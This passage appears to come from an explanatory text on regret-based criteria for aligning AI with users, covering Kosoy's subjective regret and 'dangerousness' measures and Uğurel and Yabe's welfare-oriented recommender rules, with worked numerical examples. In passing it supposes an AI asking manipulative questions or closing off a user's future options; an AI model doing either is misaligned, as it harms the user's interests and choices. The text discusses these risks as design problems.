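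The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor. If the learner asked Kleinberg and colleagues' divided user what to show next and her impulsive side answered, the bound would guarantee only that the learner served her nearly as well as her impulses would. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 algorithm by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, can do better than its mentor. It approaches the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This stronger guarantee requires assuming that the possible situations and the hypotheses about the world are both finite in number.

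### Regret by the user's own beliefs

Kosoy has also proposed a regret criterion for alignment itself. Her benchmark is an ideal agent that knows everything the user knows, including what the user values, but doesn't know which of the user's beliefs are true. *Subjective regret* is the utility that the user would expect from this agent minus the utility that she would expect from the AI:

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\text{user}}[U \mid \pi] - E_{\text{user}}[U \mid \pi_{\text{AI}}]$$

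Here $U$ is the user's utility, $\pi$ is any course of action, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the one the AI follows, and $E_{\text{user}}$ is an average weighted by the user's beliefs. The AI counts as aligned if, as its discount factor approaches 1 and it plans further ahead, its shortfall becomes negligible relative to what is at stake.

This changes what the AI has to do in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the user has no idea which action leads where, the ideal agent has to guess too, so the AI has no subjective regret even if it guesses wrong. If she does know, an AI that guesses has a large regret, so it has to ask her before it acts. A learner that only watched her clicks could not ask her.

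In Kosoy's design, the AI asks its questions in a formal language, with an explanation in ordinary words that the user can accept or reject. Because a question can be manipulative, the AI chooses with some randomness among questions that are good enough, instead of always asking the one that scores best. This assumes that useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones.

The criterion measures the AI against the user's beliefs, even when they are wrong. Suppose the worker in the music example is certain that calm music is worth only 0.7 to her. A service that always played the singer would then have no subjective regret, although she would actually lose 0.2 per song. If she were unsure instead, the ideal agent might try some calm music first, and the AI would have to do about as well as that agent.

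To extend the criterion to people who change their minds, Kosoy treats the user at each moment as a separate player with her own beliefs and values. The AI then has reason to help her find out what she already values, but not to change those values. So Bob's current values would count against a plan to convert him, even though his later self would welcome it.

Her own objection to the criterion is that it guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. An AI could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to know that it shouldn't. More capable systems might avoid this problem, but people would first have to avoid a catastrophe from the less capable ones.

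Kosoy therefore adds a second requirement, that running the AI shouldn't make things worse than leaving it off. Suppose the user expects a better system to arrive in a year. If the present AI stays off, the better system will be worth 100 to the user. If it runs, the user gains 10 during the year, but the AI closes off so many options that the better system can then provide only 60. Over the year alone, the user is 10 better off with the AI. Kosoy's measure, which she calls *dangerousness*, also counts what happens after the better system takes over, and comes to 100 − (10 + 60) = 30. An acceptable AI would have to keep this figure close to zero or below, whatever event marked the handover.

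It isn't clear that an AI could meet this requirement. Kosoy gives several reasons to think it could, but also points out that if the user needs to hear arguments for and against the AI's explanations, the AI can never be certain that one more argument wouldn't change her answer.

### Comparing with what the user would have chosen

Kosoy has also suggested the simpler principle that an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if she handled them herself. A recommender could apply a similar test to each suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) do this for outings in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, since a user who travels across town to a disappointing restaurant has also wasted the journey. They define her welfare as the benefit of the outing minus the time and money she spends getting there.

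One of their rules allows a suggestion only if it is likely enough to leave the user no worse off than staying at home. Another allows it only if her expected regret is small. Regret here means what the user loses by following the advice, unlike a bandit algorithm's regret, which is what the algorithm loses by choosing badly.

Uğurel and Yabe describe the benchmark for the second rule as the best option the user would have chosen on her own, but their formula defines it as the best of all the available options, whether or not she would have found it. Whether the rule helps her can depend on which benchmark is used.

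Suppose a user would otherwise go to her usual café, which is worth 5 to her. Of two new restaurants, one is worth 10 to her and the other 6, but the recommender can't distinguish them. Suggesting either one is worth 8 on average, so it has no expected regret compared with the café. Compared with the best option, it has an expected regret of 2, because half the time she will end up at the restaurant worth 4 less. If the rule allows an expected regret of at most 1, the recommender makes no suggestion and she goes to the café, although even the worse restaurant would have suited her better.

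The café is a more useful benchmark here, but it is easy to beat. A recommender that always sent her to the restaurant worth 6 would pass every time, and she would miss out on 4 per visit.

Both versions require the recommender to estimate what the user would gain from each option. The first also requires it to predict what she would have done without its advice, which a real service can't observe. Uğurel and Yabe therefore test their rules on simulated travellers, whose welfare they can calculate exactly. A service that estimated welfare from clicks would have the same mismatch as in the music example.
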